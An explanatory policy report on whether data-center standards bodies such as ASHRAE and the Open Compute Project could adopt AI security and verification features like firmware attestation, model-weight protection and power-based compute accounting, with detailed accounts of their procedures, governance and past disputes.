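# Can data-center hardware standards bodies carry AI security and verification features?

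## What would a hardware standard have to carry, and how does a standard bind anyone?

Data-center hardware standards are published rules for building, cooling, connecting and checking the equipment in a data center. Most come from private bodies, and companies follow them by choice. ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, writes the rules for cooling and building energy use. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, publishes designs for servers and their components. Other bodies, including the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), DMTF, PCI-SIG and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), write the protocols for verifying a piece of hardware's identity and the software it runs. Some policy researchers now want standards like these to also protect AI models from theft and let outsiders check what AI chips are doing.

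### The layers of an AI data center

The outermost layer of a data center is the building, with its power supply, cooling plant, doors and guards. The building contains racks, which are tall frames that hold servers. The servers carry accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the AI computation. The chipmaker NVIDIA sells a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), grouped in modules of two GPUs and one CPU. By NVIDIA's figures, a site drawing 100 megawatts can support about 40,000 of these GPUs, or about 550 racks. A network called NVLink connects the GPUs within a rack, and an InfiniBand or Ethernet network connects the racks to each other.

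Firmware is the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system and starts and controls a chip. A single server has many pieces of it, on the GPUs, network cards, storage controllers and motherboard. The motherboard also has a small service processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators remotely restart the machine, change how it boots and install new firmware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ranks firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centers, because malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate effort.

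### Measurement, attestation and trusted execution

The proposals for AI security and verification rest largely on a few existing mechanisms. A root of trust is the small part of a chip that everything else relies on to check firmware and hold keys. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware, code or settings, a short fingerprint that changes if the original does. It is recorded so that someone can check it later. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a machine starting up. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which can in turn measure an application. Each stage records the next one's measurement before handing over control, so a doctored bootloader runs too late to hide the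 change.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the firmware or code it runs. The chip signs its measurements with its private key and sends them to a verifier, which compares them with known values. A relying party then acts on the verifier's result, for instance by letting the machine onto a network. Attestation differs from secure boot, in which a device refuses to load firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that secure boot stores no secret on the device, only a public key that must be protected from overwriting. Attestation requires a secret key, and anyone who extracts it can forge the statements.

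A passed check shows only that the code matches an entry on a list. Whoever wrote the list decides whether the code deserves to be there. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe machines in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. It can hold one application or a whole virtual machine, and it can attest to the code inside it. The industry calls this confidential computing. NVIDIA advertises it as covering the full Vera Rubin rack, but the abstract of a company talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still lists the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches "as a unified trusted system".

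### Three features, each as a requirement

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A standard for weight security might require a key server to release the decryption key only to accelerators whose attestation matches an approved list. Birkholz and colleagues describe nearly this arrangement as a use case, in which a manufacturer ships a device containing an encrypted model that it wants to hide even from the customer. The manufacturer's server releases the key only after checking the device's protected environment. In a data center, the AI company's key server would be the relying party, and the weights would be readable only inside TEEs. How much more protection is needed depends on the attacker. RAND, a research organization, grades attackers from amateurs (SL1) to the most capable states (SL5).

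A standard for attestation to outside parties might require every component with firmware to produce a signed measurement that a named outsider can check. Much of the groundwork already exists for checks that operators run on their own machines. Birkholz and colleagues allow for composite devices, in which one lead component gathers the evidence from all the others and passes it to the verifier. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* recommends capturing a measurement of the first changeable code that runs on each processor. To rely on the signed measurements, an outsider also needs the reference values for each firmware version from each supplier, and a reason to trust the keys that the suppliers put in their chips.

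Usage verification gives outsiders checkable evidence of what computation was done on AI chips. Hodgkins, Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, write that hardware could verifiably report the quantity of compute used for training and the cluster's configuration and location. A standard might, for example, require the operator to prove that no training run in the past year used more than 10^26 operations. NVIDIA rates its 100-megawatt site at 160 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, so at full speed the site would pass that limit in about a week. Real runs are slower than the rated speed, so chip counts give only an upper limit on the compute used. The operator would need a record kept over months, across every chip, with some assurance that no chip was left out, and a measurement taken at startup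 provides neither.

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), considers verifying more than quantities. It suggests that developers could prove that a model passed certain safety evaluations, or that its training included specific safeguards, without exposing sensitive information.

### Aarne's case for a standard

Onni Aarne, who works on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has made the most direct argument for putting such features into standards. In a short talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed that builders treat verifiability as a security property in its own right. A data center is verifiable in this sense if its operator or users can make claims about how it is set up and what it is doing that third parties can check. Attestation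 and confidential computing already provide parts of this, in what Aarne called a "patchwork". Aarne proposed extending them across the whole site and adding verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could view. An operator could then prove a model's general architecture, for example, without revealing its weights.

Aarne expects commercial motives to come first. Customers would trust the service more, AI companies could show regulators from moment to moment that they meet security requirements, and deployment abroad would be safer. Later, governments might use the same tools to check compliance with an international agreement, such as one requiring a given model to run only with particular safeguards. The technology still needs research to finish the protocols and the physical security, and it needs standards. Aarne argues that without precise standards, governments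 cannot mandate the technology or really make agreements about it.

The point about precision seems right, because a treaty or contract that says "attest your firmware" gives the other side nothing to check until someone specifies which components, in what format and against whose list. A voluntary industry body does not have to write that specification, since a government can write its own rules, and even a precise specification does not make anyone obey it.

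The gap is well documented. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, reported that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined the most widely used security standards and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. It recommended an overlay, a set of additions and changes that adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to one setting. In July 2026 Guo and Tomlinson still found a lack of established standards. They recommend "verification-by-design", with continuous compliance results that would build trust among users, operators and exporters, but their one paragraph on it contains nothing an auditor could test.

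### Four kinds of document

The word "standard" covers documents of different standing. A consensus standard is approved under rules for openness, balance of interests, public comment and appeal. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the bodies that write these standards. ANSI (2025) sets the minimum rules, and ANSI (2026) confirms that they remain in effect. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and objectors must get a written answer and have a right of appeal. ANSI's example of consensus is a vote in which a majority of the committee takes part and two-thirds of those voting approve.

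ANSI's historical criteria for balance bar any single interest group from holding more than a third of the seats on a committee dealing with safety-related standards, or a majority on any other committee. The number of seats chipmakers may fill could therefore depend on whether a rule on model weights counts as "safety-related". Practice is looser than these limits. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) found in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in different ways, sometimes dramatically so.

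A consortium specification is a technical document that an industry group approves under its own membership rules. Those rules typically do not provide the full set of openness, balance and appeal rights expected of a consensus standard. This limits the specification's use in government contracts, because the US Office of Management and Budget (2016), in *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, directs federal agencies to prefer consensus standards. Agencies may still use a consortium specification if the market widely uses it and no consensus standard would serve.

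Government agencies issue guidance, such as the NIST draft, after public comment, and companies outside government are free to ignore it. A vendor specification, such as NVIDIA's for its rack, describes one company's own product, and the company can change it at will. It may still shape the market more than any committee's text because, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes, the small number of AI hardware vendors weakens buyers' bargaining position.

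Broad agreement on a text does not make it a requirement. The attestation architecture by Birkholz and colleagues has the consensus of the IETF community, but the IETF published it as "informational". It supplies a common vocabulary and sets no requirements for products to meet.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The World Trade Organization defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory" (reproduced in ANSI 2022), while compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory. A standard can become mandatory, or gain force while remaining voluntary, in four ways.

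Purchase contracts are the simplest way to make a standard binding. A buyer writes the standard into the order, and a supplier that ignores it loses the sale. Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers and buy hardware in bulk, can do this on their own authority. The Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to use consensus standards in procurement and regulation unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and to report their reasons when they write their own standard instead.

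Certification works through reputation and access. It is one form of conformity assessment, which means any demonstration that a product or organization meets specified requirements. Such assessment ranges from independent testing and inspection down to a supplier's own declaration that it complies. IAPS expects a standard for AI data centers to let companies signal their security credibly to investors, insurers and customers. This puts pressure on companies only as long as those parties ask for the certificate.

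Building codes turn some standards into conditions for construction. ASHRAE's energy standard, 90.1, is the nearest example. When a new edition appears, the Department of Energy determines whether it would make buildings more energy efficient. If so, every state must certify within two years that it has acted on the new edition. For the 2022 edition, the deadline was March 6, 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *State Certifications*. Local inspectors then enforce the codes by approving or refusing construction documents. However, data centers were mostly exempt from 90.1 until the rules changed, according to an older trade article, Mission Critical's *Building Energy Codes and ASHRAE 90.1*. Building permits are also poorly suited to firmware, which keeps changing after the building opens.

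Law is the most direct way to make a standard binding. *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), notes that standards may become technical regulations "if mandated by law". A legislature or regulator can copy the standard's text into a rule or refer to it there. Export licences could incorporate a standard in a similar way, and IAPS lists export requirements among the possible uses of a data-center security standard.

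### A test for each venue

These routes suggest that a venue, meaning any body that writes standards, can carry a feature if the feature falls within the venue's scope, its members have reason to agree, someone can test conformity, and someone enforces the result. A venue that fails to meet one of these conditions may still produce a useful document, but another institution would have to supply what is missing.

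A standards body's scope depends partly on its charter and partly on its expertise. Whether its members would agree on a standard is harder to predict. IAPS argues that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because some of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and on national security. The companies voting on a weight-security rule would often have to pay for it themselves. But IAPS also notes that security features cost less to include in a new data center than to add to a finished one, so companies that expect an eventual requirement have some reason to settle it early.

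Whether anyone can test conformity depends heavily on wording. An auditor can only give an opinion on whether an operator meets "Operators shall protect model weights", but can test "The key server shall refuse any accelerator whose measurements are not on the approved list" by presenting an unlisted measurement and checking that the server refuses. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to weigh the clarity of a standard's language and their own ability to enforce compliance before they adopt it. Enforcement requires someone who can withhold something, such as a buyer who can withhold an order, a certifier a certificate, an inspector a permit, or a regulator a licence. The conditions also conflict, because wording precise enough to test shows each member exactly what compliance will cost.

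## Can ASHRAE's building and cooling standards carry security or verification?

Standards written by ASHRAE's committees can become part of building law, which makes the committees attractive to anyone who wants an enforceable data-center rule. However, in its current procedures, ASHRAE (2026) limits its standards work to heating, refrigeration, air conditioning, ventilation and "the allied arts and sciences". That scope excludes firmware and cryptographic keys but includes electricity and heat meters, whose readings some researchers hope to use to check how much computation a data center performs.

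### Guidance and standards

ASHRAE's Technical Committee 9.9, with about 400 members, writes guidance on data-center temperature, humidity and cooling. Separate project committees write the formal standards, which ANSI then approves. Standard 90.4 sets minimum energy efficiency for data centers, and Standard 127 specifies how to test the air-conditioning units that cool them. ASHRAE's *Data Center Resource Page* lists the 2025 edition of 90.4 and the 2020 edition of 127.

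Committee 9.9 grew out of a group that thermal engineers from several computer makers formed in 1999, according to the trade magazine Electronics Cooling. Until its *Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments* appeared in 2004, the industry had no single source for the temperature and humidity its equipment needed. The guidelines now give a recommended range for long-term operation and several wider "allowable" classes for short periods. Class A1 permits air up to 32°C, and class A2 up to 35°C. Manufacturers test their equipment against the allowable classes, and operators design their cooling around the recommended range.

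Server manufacturers and data-center operators both had good reason to use the same temperature ranges, because a manufacturer has to assume some room temperature when it tests a server and an operator has to choose one when it buys a cooling plant. The manufacturers also knew what their equipment could tolerate. When the committee added classes with wider ranges, ACHR News (2011) reported that representatives of the major manufacturers had agreed on them. The wider classes let operators cool with outside air for more of the year. European Union law later required manufacturers to declare which class each server meets. A rule that opened firmware measurements or usage records to outsiders would benefit operators much less, so the success of the thermal guidelines is weak evidence that such a rule would spread by itself.

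Guidance can also enter a standard by reference. In an addendum to 90.4, ASHRAE (2025) lists the fifth edition of the thermal guidelines as a normative reference, a document that the standard's requirements rely on. The same list includes the National Electrical Code and a telecommunications industry standard for data-center infrastructure. A project committee can therefore use another body's text instead of writing its own. Under ASHRAE's procedures, making compliance with such a text mandatory is a substantive change, which requires a committee vote and a public review.

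### How a change passes

ASHRAE's Standards Committee sets up each project committee, and a subcommittee approves the members after a public call. A project committee needs at least five voting members. Members sit as individuals, except that government agencies, trade associations and public interest groups can hold seats as organizations. Corporations cannot, and no company may have more than one vote. ASHRAE classifies members as producers, users or general interest, based partly on their present and past sources of income, and applies the same historical balance limits as ANSI. The 2025 addendum lists 42 members of the 90.4 committee, 24 of them voting, so 13 votes would approve a change.

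The committee votes on a draft before the public sees it. The draft goes straight to public review if nobody votes against it with a stated reason, nobody credibly threatens to sue, and the committee's overseer reports no breach of procedure. Otherwise, the overseeing subcommittee has to approve it first. Recent public reviews have lasted 45 days, although reviews of limited revisions may last only 30.

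The committee must consider every comment and tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. If it makes substantive changes to the draft, the new text goes out for another review. Voting members also see the unresolved objections and may change their votes. ASHRAE can still publish over an objection if a majority of the project committee's voting members approve and the Standards Committee agrees.

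An objector then has 15 business days to appeal and must normally pay a fee. Publication usually stops until a panel decides. The objector can only claim that ASHRAE broke its own procedures, so a hyperscaler that lost a vote on metering could not ask the panel to rule that metering was a bad idea. It could argue that the requirement exceeded ASHRAE's registered scope, because the procedures make staying within scope a condition of approval, and that argument would be easy to make against a firmware rule.

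A recent revision of Standard 127 gives an idea of how long ASHRAE takes to revise a standard. ASHRAE (2025) opened the first draft of addendum b for comment on January 24, 2025, and a second, more limited review ended on December 8, according to ASHRAE's *Standards Actions* (2025). The two reviews spanned 318 days, not counting the drafting before them or the approvals after. The last formal step, ANSI approval, can be quick. For an addendum to Standard 90.1, it came 25 days after approval by ASHRAE's own Standards Committee (ASHRAE, 2025).

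ASHRAE also has an emergency procedure that lets its president amend a standard without the full process, but only to correct errors that would undermine the standard or endanger health or safety. The amendment lapses after two years unless ASHRAE approves a permanent correction. The ordinary process would be fast enough for a rule on where to put meters, but too slow for a list of approved firmware.

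### How Standard 90.4 becomes mandatory

Standard 90.4 becomes law mainly through the International Energy Conservation Code, a model code that states and cities can adopt. The code's publisher rejected proposals to include 90.4 in the 2018 edition because the standard was new and had not gone through review, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *The development of ASHRAE 90.4*. The 2021 edition included parts of 90.4 but replaced its limits on cooling energy with stricter ones. The 2024 edition requires data centers to comply with sections 6 and 8 of 90.4, which cover cooling and electrical systems, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *How to coordinate IECC, ASHRAE 90.1 and ASHRAE 90.4 for data centers*. Oregon and Washington had written parts of the 2019 edition of 90.4 into their own rules, according to ASHRAE's fact sheet *Standard 90.4-2022*.

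These codes adopt particular sections, so where a requirement appears matters. A metering rule in section 8 could become law when a state updates its code, while the same rule in a new section on security would need a separate decision by the people who write the code. References to editions can also cause confusion. ASHRAE's fact sheet says that the 2021 code relies on the 2019 edition of 90.4, but Consulting-Specifying Engineer concludes that the code must mean the 2016 edition, the only one with the kind of limit the code uses.

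Standard 90.4 sets limits on two numbers that a designer calculates before construction. The mechanical load component is the energy used for cooling divided by the energy used by the computing equipment. The electrical loss component is the share of power lost on the way to the computers. Electronics Cooling warns that these calculations would probably not match the efficiency of the finished site. Compute verification would need ongoing readings from the working site, after the building inspector's role has normally ended.

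### The 2010 dispute over cooling rules

A 2010 addendum known as "bu" ended data centers' exemption from Standard 90.1 and required many of them to install economizers, which use cool outdoor conditions to reduce the need for mechanical chillers. Three years earlier, the US Environmental Protection Agency had reported that data centers used about 1.5% of the country's electricity and forecast that their consumption would double by 2012. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer, the addendum surprised the industry. Data center operators were well represented on Committee 9.9, but a different committee wrote Standard 90.1.

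In April 2010, executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nokia, Digital Realty Trust and DuPont Fabros published an open letter against the draft. They wanted efficiency standards to be "performance-based, not prescriptive", as Data Center Knowledge quoted them, meaning that ASHRAE would set the required efficiency and let operators choose the technology.

ASHRAE replied in a comment under the letter on Google's blog (2010). It pointed to eight exceptions in the draft and to an existing alternative that let builders omit economizers if they saved energy in other ways. One commenter thought large companies should use this alternative, but feared that local governments might remove it when they adopted the standard into their codes. This fear was plausible, since Chris Crosby, who signed the letter for Digital Realty Trust, later said in Data Center Frontier's *ASHRAE Standards* that permit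 officials "can interpret the code how they want".

ASHRAE adopted the economizer requirement anyway, but over the next six years it gave the companies much of what they had asked for. A later addendum relaxed the requirement for computer rooms. PNNL, a US government laboratory, counted that addendum among five that made the standard less energy-efficient. The 2013 edition of 90.1 added an alternative for computer rooms based on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total energy to the energy its computing equipment uses. Committee 9.9 helped write this alternative, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *First alternative compliance path in ASHRAE 90.1-2013*.

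Committee 9.9 also asked for a separate data-center standard. ASHRAE proposed one, the future 90.4, in late 2012 and soon drafted definitions to move data centers out of the scope of 90.1, according to Fuel Oil News' *ASHRAE Seeks Input on Revisions to Data Centers in 90.1 Energy Standard*. The first public review of 90.4 drew more than 600 comments in 45 days, and final approval came in mid-2016. The standard set overall efficiency limits and left the cooling method open. Its committee chair, Ron Jarnagin, told Building Design + Construction that the committee had tried not to "stifle innovation".

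The companies may have been right. By 2014, data centers' electricity use had risen by only about 15% from its 2006 level, which Consulting-Specifying Engineer attributes mostly to the growth of large cloud data centers. Many of the letter's signatories had by then adopted economizers by choice. But their argument relied on energy use being "easily measured", and there is no comparable way to measure how well a site protects model weights. A security standard would probably have to prescribe particular protections, so it would be the kind of rule these companies fought.

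### The 2026 framework for AI data centers

ASHRAE's newest work on AI is about energy. On June 10, 2026, ASHRAE (2026) announced an AI Data Center Energy Performance Framework, written with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association. The laboratory coordinated the work, ASHRAE wrote the guidance on cooling and overall facility performance, and the manufacturers' association contributed expertise on electrical systems and safety.

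The framework covers new and existing sites, from planning through construction to daily operation. Its recommendations vary with climate and equipment density. The announcement lists cooling, energy and water use, and reliability among the framework's subjects, but doesn't mention cybersecurity or verification by outsiders. The partners can update the framework online, which makes it easier to extend than a formal standard, but as guidance it is not binding.

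### What ASHRAE could require

ASHRAE could most plausibly contribute a metering standard. Most ASHRAE standards describe methods of measurement or testing, so its committees know how to write requirements that an inspector can check. A metering standard could specify where to place power and heat sensors, how accurate they must be, and how often to calibrate them and record their readings. The 90.4 committee could justify all of this on energy grounds, so its members would not need to care about AI.

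ASHRAE has already worked with a computing standards body on something similar. Its Committee 9.9 defined a common set of power and cooling readings for servers, and DMTF added them to Redfish, its interface for managing servers remotely, in 2018. Electronics Cooling describes this as the industry's first agreement on such a set. ASHRAE could again define the physical quantities while DMTF or another computing body specified how a meter signs its readings. Some other institution would have to decide which outsiders may see the data and what happens when the readings are inconsistent.

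### From power readings to computation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such readings could support "compute accounting", in which an inspector estimates how much AI computation a site performed and compares the total with the jobs the operator declared. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of the computation, the site cannot have hosted a large secret project. The inspector also needs a way to confirm that the declared jobs really ran.

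One version counts chip-hours. Electricity meters on the power supply to each server show how long its chips were active. The inspector then calculates how many of those hours the declared jobs explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10^26 operations on the 40,000-GPU site described earlier. NVIDIA's figures imply a peak of 4 × 10^15 operations a second for each GPU. At 40% utilization, the run would take about 17.4 million GPU-hours, or 60% of what the site can supply in 30 days. At 50%, it would take 13.9 million. If the operator achieves 50% while the inspector assumes 40%, the inspector would wrongly attribute about 3.5 million GPU-hours of other work to the declared run, equal to about 4,800 GPUs running for the whole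 month.

To close this gap, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector assume a high utilization. An honest operator with less efficient software might then be unable to account for all its hours. The researchers suggest estimating what utilization operators can achieve in practice and helping them reach it.

Another version uses energy to estimate total operations. The inspector multiplies the power the chips draw at each moment by the operations they perform per joule, and adds up the results over time. Operations per joule are hard to determine because they depend on the type of arithmetic, memory traffic, and the chip's clock speed and cooling. Even the time of day can matter. Meta saw Llama 3's training speed vary by 1–2% over the day.

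The meter adds its own error. If it is accurate to 1% on a site drawing 120 MW, it can leave 1.2 MW unexplained, enough to power about 1,000 accelerators at 1.2 kW each. Those accelerators also need processors, networking and cooling, and NVIDIA's figures for a whole site come to 2.5 kW per GPU, which would reduce the number to 480.

Whether this matters depends on the rule. At 40% utilization, 1,000 of these GPUs would need about two years to perform 10^26 operations, so a limit of that size can tolerate one site's margin of error. Ten such sites could hide 10,000 GPUs, which would need only about ten weeks. This worst case assumes that every meter reads low and the operator knows it; independent errors would partly cancel out.

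When meters are closer to the chips, inspectors have less power use from other equipment to subtract. However, Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters might cover a whole site, while precise readings for each chip could require changes to server design. The meters also need protection from tampering, and inspectors would have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

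Heat measurements can cross-check the electricity meters, because nearly all the electricity that computers consume becomes heat. The rate at which cooling water removes heat equals its mass flow times its heat capacity times its temperature rise. Removing 120 MW with a 10°C rise takes about 2,900 kilograms of water a second. A large mismatch between the heat removed and the metered electricity would suggest a hidden power supply. However, an error of only 0.1°C in the temperature rise changes the result by 1%, so it would be hard to detect the same missing 1.2 MW from heat measurements.

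### Why power says little about what ran

Many different jobs can produce the same power reading. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, and they see "no simple way" to deduce its rate of computation from physical measurements. A chip also uses energy to move data, and training software often repeats calculations to avoid storing their results. The same reading might therefore correspond to one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was answering users' questions.

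ASHRAE's own power forecasts predict how much power servers will draw from the type of work they do. They divide computing into eight types of workload because similar servers can draw very different amounts of power, depending on how their owners configure them for each type. Power can be predicted fairly well from the workload, but identifying the workload from power alone is harder because many workloads could produce the same power draw.

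A detailed record over time narrows the list of possible jobs because training and other jobs can produce recognizable patterns. An inspector could run a declared job on trusted hardware to learn what its pattern should look like. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might find a way to finish the declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its expected pattern, then use the remaining hours for something else. They call for research into whether such deception would work. Even an authentic pattern would not identify the training data or show whether the developer had run a required safety test. An inspector would need evidence from the chips or the network, or a partial rerun of the job, to check those things.

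## How does a proposal become an Open Compute Project specification?

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is a non-profit with more than 500 corporate members, including some of the largest buyers of AI hardware and the companies that design it. It publishes specifications for servers and accelerators, which could supply better evidence of computation than power meters do. Its scope includes firmware and cryptographic keys, which ASHRAE's does not, but its documents have less formal standing than ASHRAE's. OCP's chief innovation officer, Cliff Grossner, said the group hosts the discussions that come before formal standards but doesn't write the standards itself (Matsumoto, 2025, *AI Changed the Datacenter Rules, as Seen at OCP Summit*).

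### Founders and board

In 2009, Facebook was growing so fast that it needed to control the cost and energy use of its data centers. A small team spent two years designing one from scratch, including the servers, racks, power supplies and cooling. The data center, in Prineville, Oregon, used 38% less energy for the same work than the company's existing sites, according to Facebook (2011). It was also 24% cheaper to run, according to the Open Compute Project (OCP). Facebook published the designs in 2011 and founded OCP with Goldman Sachs, the computer engineer Andy Bechtolsheim, Intel and the hosting company Rackspace (Facebook, *ELI5 Open Compute Project*, 2021). The founders wanted to develop hardware the way programmers develop open-source software, with many companies improving shared designs.

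Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Bechtolsheim held the board seats until October 2025, when AMD, Arm and NVIDIA joined them, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Adds AMD, ARM, NVIDIA to Board*. OCP's chief executive, George Tchaparian, also has a vote. Chen and Chen's *Arm, AMD, and Nvidia join OCP board as AWS remains absent* points out that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had no seat after the expansion. The board approves new top-level projects, such as those for servers, storage and security. A separate Steering Committee votes on the specifications these projects produce.

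### From abstract to publication

Suppose a chipmaker and a cloud company want a specification that requires every accelerator to send a signed measurement to an outside verifier. Open Compute Project's *How to Contribute* sets out the steps. The companies introduce the idea to the relevant project, probably Security in this case, and send its leads an abstract. If the leads approve, the companies sign a licence agreement and write the specification on an OCP template. They present the draft to the project and respond to feedback. The project leads and the project's Steering Committee representative must both approve the draft before the full committee considers it.

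The committee meets monthly, and a majority of its representatives must vote in favor. Open Compute Project's *Steering Committee Agenda & Notes* (2025) scheduled five contributions for September 4, 2025, at 15-minute intervals. One was version 1.0 of L.O.C.K., a specification for managing the encryption keys of storage drives. It came from Google, Microsoft and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. Committee members were to receive access to the documents after the meeting, so their review probably went beyond the short presentation.

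If the vote succeeds, a 30-day opt-out period begins. The contributors can wait for it to end or waive it, and OCP staff then publish the specification in a public database.

### Patents and the opt-out

Contributors keep their patents and copyrights in what they submit. According to Open Compute Project's *Operating Structure and Policy* (2024), every licence in use lets others use and modify the contributed material without a fee. OCP prefers a pair of agreements adapted from the Open Web Foundation's model licences for technical specifications. Contributors usually sign the first when they start work and the second after the committee approves the text. The second grants the rights others need to use the specification. A rival chipmaker could then build the attestation feature without paying the contributors for the patents the agreement covers.

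These agreements bind only the companies that sign them. A company that held a relevant patent and joined the project's calls without signing could still demand payment later.

OCP's instructions do not define the opt-out period. In patent policies, such a period usually gives contributors a last chance to withhold a patent, or to withdraw altogether, before the licence takes effect. OCP's opt-out period falls between the vote and publication, which fits this purpose. It therefore protects contributors' intellectual property and does not give outsiders a chance to object to the specification.

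### Who votes

Under the March 2024 policy, the Steering Committee has three co-chairs and one representative from each top-level project. Each project's community elects its representative for two years, and the OCP Foundation, the organization's staff body, selects the co-chairs for the same term. Representatives and co-chairs must all come from companies in the three most expensive membership tiers, and all of them vote on specifications.

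Higher fees also buy more votes in the elections for the committee, as Open Compute Project's *Membership Levels & Overview* shows:

| Tier | Annual fee | Votes in committee elections | Limit on leadership posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | On request | 0 | One project lead |
| Community | $5,000 | 0 | One project lead |
| Silver | $25,000 | 1 | 15% of each type |
| Gold | $40,000 | 2 | 20% of each type |
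| Platinum | $50,000 | 3 | 25% of each type |

A Platinum member pays twice as much as a Silver member and gets three times as many votes. These votes only help elect representatives, who each have one vote on a specification.

OCP also added a rule in March 2024 that two people from the same company may not lead the same project, subproject or workstream. OCP's *Tiered Membership Requirements and Benefits Policy* (2024) allows an organization only one seat on each governing body.

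The Steering Committee does not seem to follow the one-seat rule. In September 2025 it had 14 members: three from Meta, two each from Google, Intel and Microsoft, and one each from AMD, Arm, Nokia, NVIDIA and Samsung. Even without the two co-chairs, whom the rule appears to exempt, Meta, Google and Microsoft each had two seats. An undated list on the Open Compute Project (OCP) website also shows three seats for Meta and two each for Google, Intel and Microsoft. OCP may be applying the looser 25% limit instead, which these numbers satisfy. If all 14 members count toward the majority, a proposal needs eight votes.

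### Base, design and product specifications

OCP used to expect each hardware specification to describe one product in full. This made specifications hard to reuse and full of patented material from the start, which discouraged other companies from joining. In 2022 OCP divided specifications into three types, which its *Evolving OCP Contribution Process* describes.

A base specification sets general requirements and interfaces. It contains few trade secrets, so competitors can write it together. For the attestation proposal, it might require every accelerator to return a signed measurement on request and specify the format. A design specification adds detail for a particular role, such as where the root of trust sits on an accelerator board and how it connects to the other chips. Usually only a few companies take part, and they may hold some discussions under non-disclosure agreements outside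 OCP. A product specification is detailed enough for several factories to build functionally identical boards. A contributor can put all three levels in one document.

An outside group could contribute most easily to the base specification, because doing so would not require owning a chip design or seeing a company's plans. But the later documents matter just as much for security. For example, a base specification might require a signature and leave the design team to decide how well the chip protects its signing key.

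Products that follow a specification can earn one of two labels. OCP Inspired requires full compliance with an approved specification. OCP Accepted also requires the contributor to publish design files detailed enough for a skilled person to manufacture or modify the product. For products based on the three-part system, compliance with a base specification is enough for Inspired, but Accepted requires compliance at the design or product level.

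Both labels require a product to meet at least four of OCP's five "tenets": efficiency, openness, impact, scale and sustainability. Security is not one of them, so a labeled product must meet security requirements only if the underlying specification includes them. OCP's policy uses "attestation" for a company's written declaration that it follows certain guidelines, which is unrelated to a chip's signed statement about its firmware.

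### Purchase orders

OCP's policies do not oblige members to build or buy what the committee approves, even if they voted for it, so a specification becomes binding mainly through purchase orders. A hyperscaler could require each accelerator to comply with version 1.0 of the attestation specification, test a sample and reject the shipment if the sample failed.

OCP had large buyers from the start. Facebook announced at the project's launch that Dell would design and build servers to the specification and that Synnex would sell complete, tested systems. AMD, Dell, HP and Intel had already helped develop the technology. Facebook was running the hardware in Prineville, so these suppliers could see that it had a customer.

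Large buyers still write many of the designs. Matsumoto's examples from 2025 include a fifth-generation cooling unit from Google and a Meta server design for NVIDIA's GB300 chips. In such cases, the company proposing the specification may already be ordering the equipment, and the vote mainly makes the design available to everyone else. Converge Digest's *Open Compute Project Summit 2025* (2025) quotes Tchaparian as saying of OCP's role, "We take hyperscale innovation and bring it to all."

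Purchase orders can only enforce what buyers want. A hyperscaler has a clear reason to check the firmware its suppliers install, because malicious firmware could harm its business, but it has much less reason to order a feature that lets outsiders check the hyperscaler.

### Compared with a consensus standard

OCP can move much faster than ASHRAE. Not counting drafting time, an OCP specification could go from project approval to publication within weeks if the contributors waive the opt-out, while the public reviews of ASHRAE's Standard 127 addendum took most of a year. Later changes are also fairly quick, although new versions and revisions need another committee vote. Corrections (errata) need approval only from the project leads and their committee representative, but they may not add new information. A list of approved firmware would therefore have to be kept outside the specification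 so that it could be updated daily.

OCP's process is fast partly because it leaves out public review. Contributors must present to the project and address feedback, but OCP's published steps, unlike ASHRAE's, don't include a public comment period or require a written answer to objectors. Outsiders can still follow much of the work. Open Compute Project's *Governance* (2023), an earlier version of the rules, allowed anyone to join project calls and committed OCP to making recordings public.

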